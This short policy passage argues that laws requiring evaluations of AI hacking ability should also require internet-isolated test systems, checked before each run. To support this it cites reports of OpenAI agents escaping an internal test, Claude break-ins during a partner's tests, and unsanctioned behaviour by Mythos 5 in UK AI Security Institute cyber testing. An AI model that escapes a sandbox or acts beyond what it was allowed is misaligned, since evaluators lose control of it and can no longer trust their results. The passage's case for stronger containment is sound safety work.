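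A law that requires more evaluations of hacking ability should also require evaluators to isolate the test systems from the internet and check the isolation before each run. These precautions are needed because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, Claude's break-ins happened in tests built by an outside partner, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has reported unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 during the institute's cyber testing.
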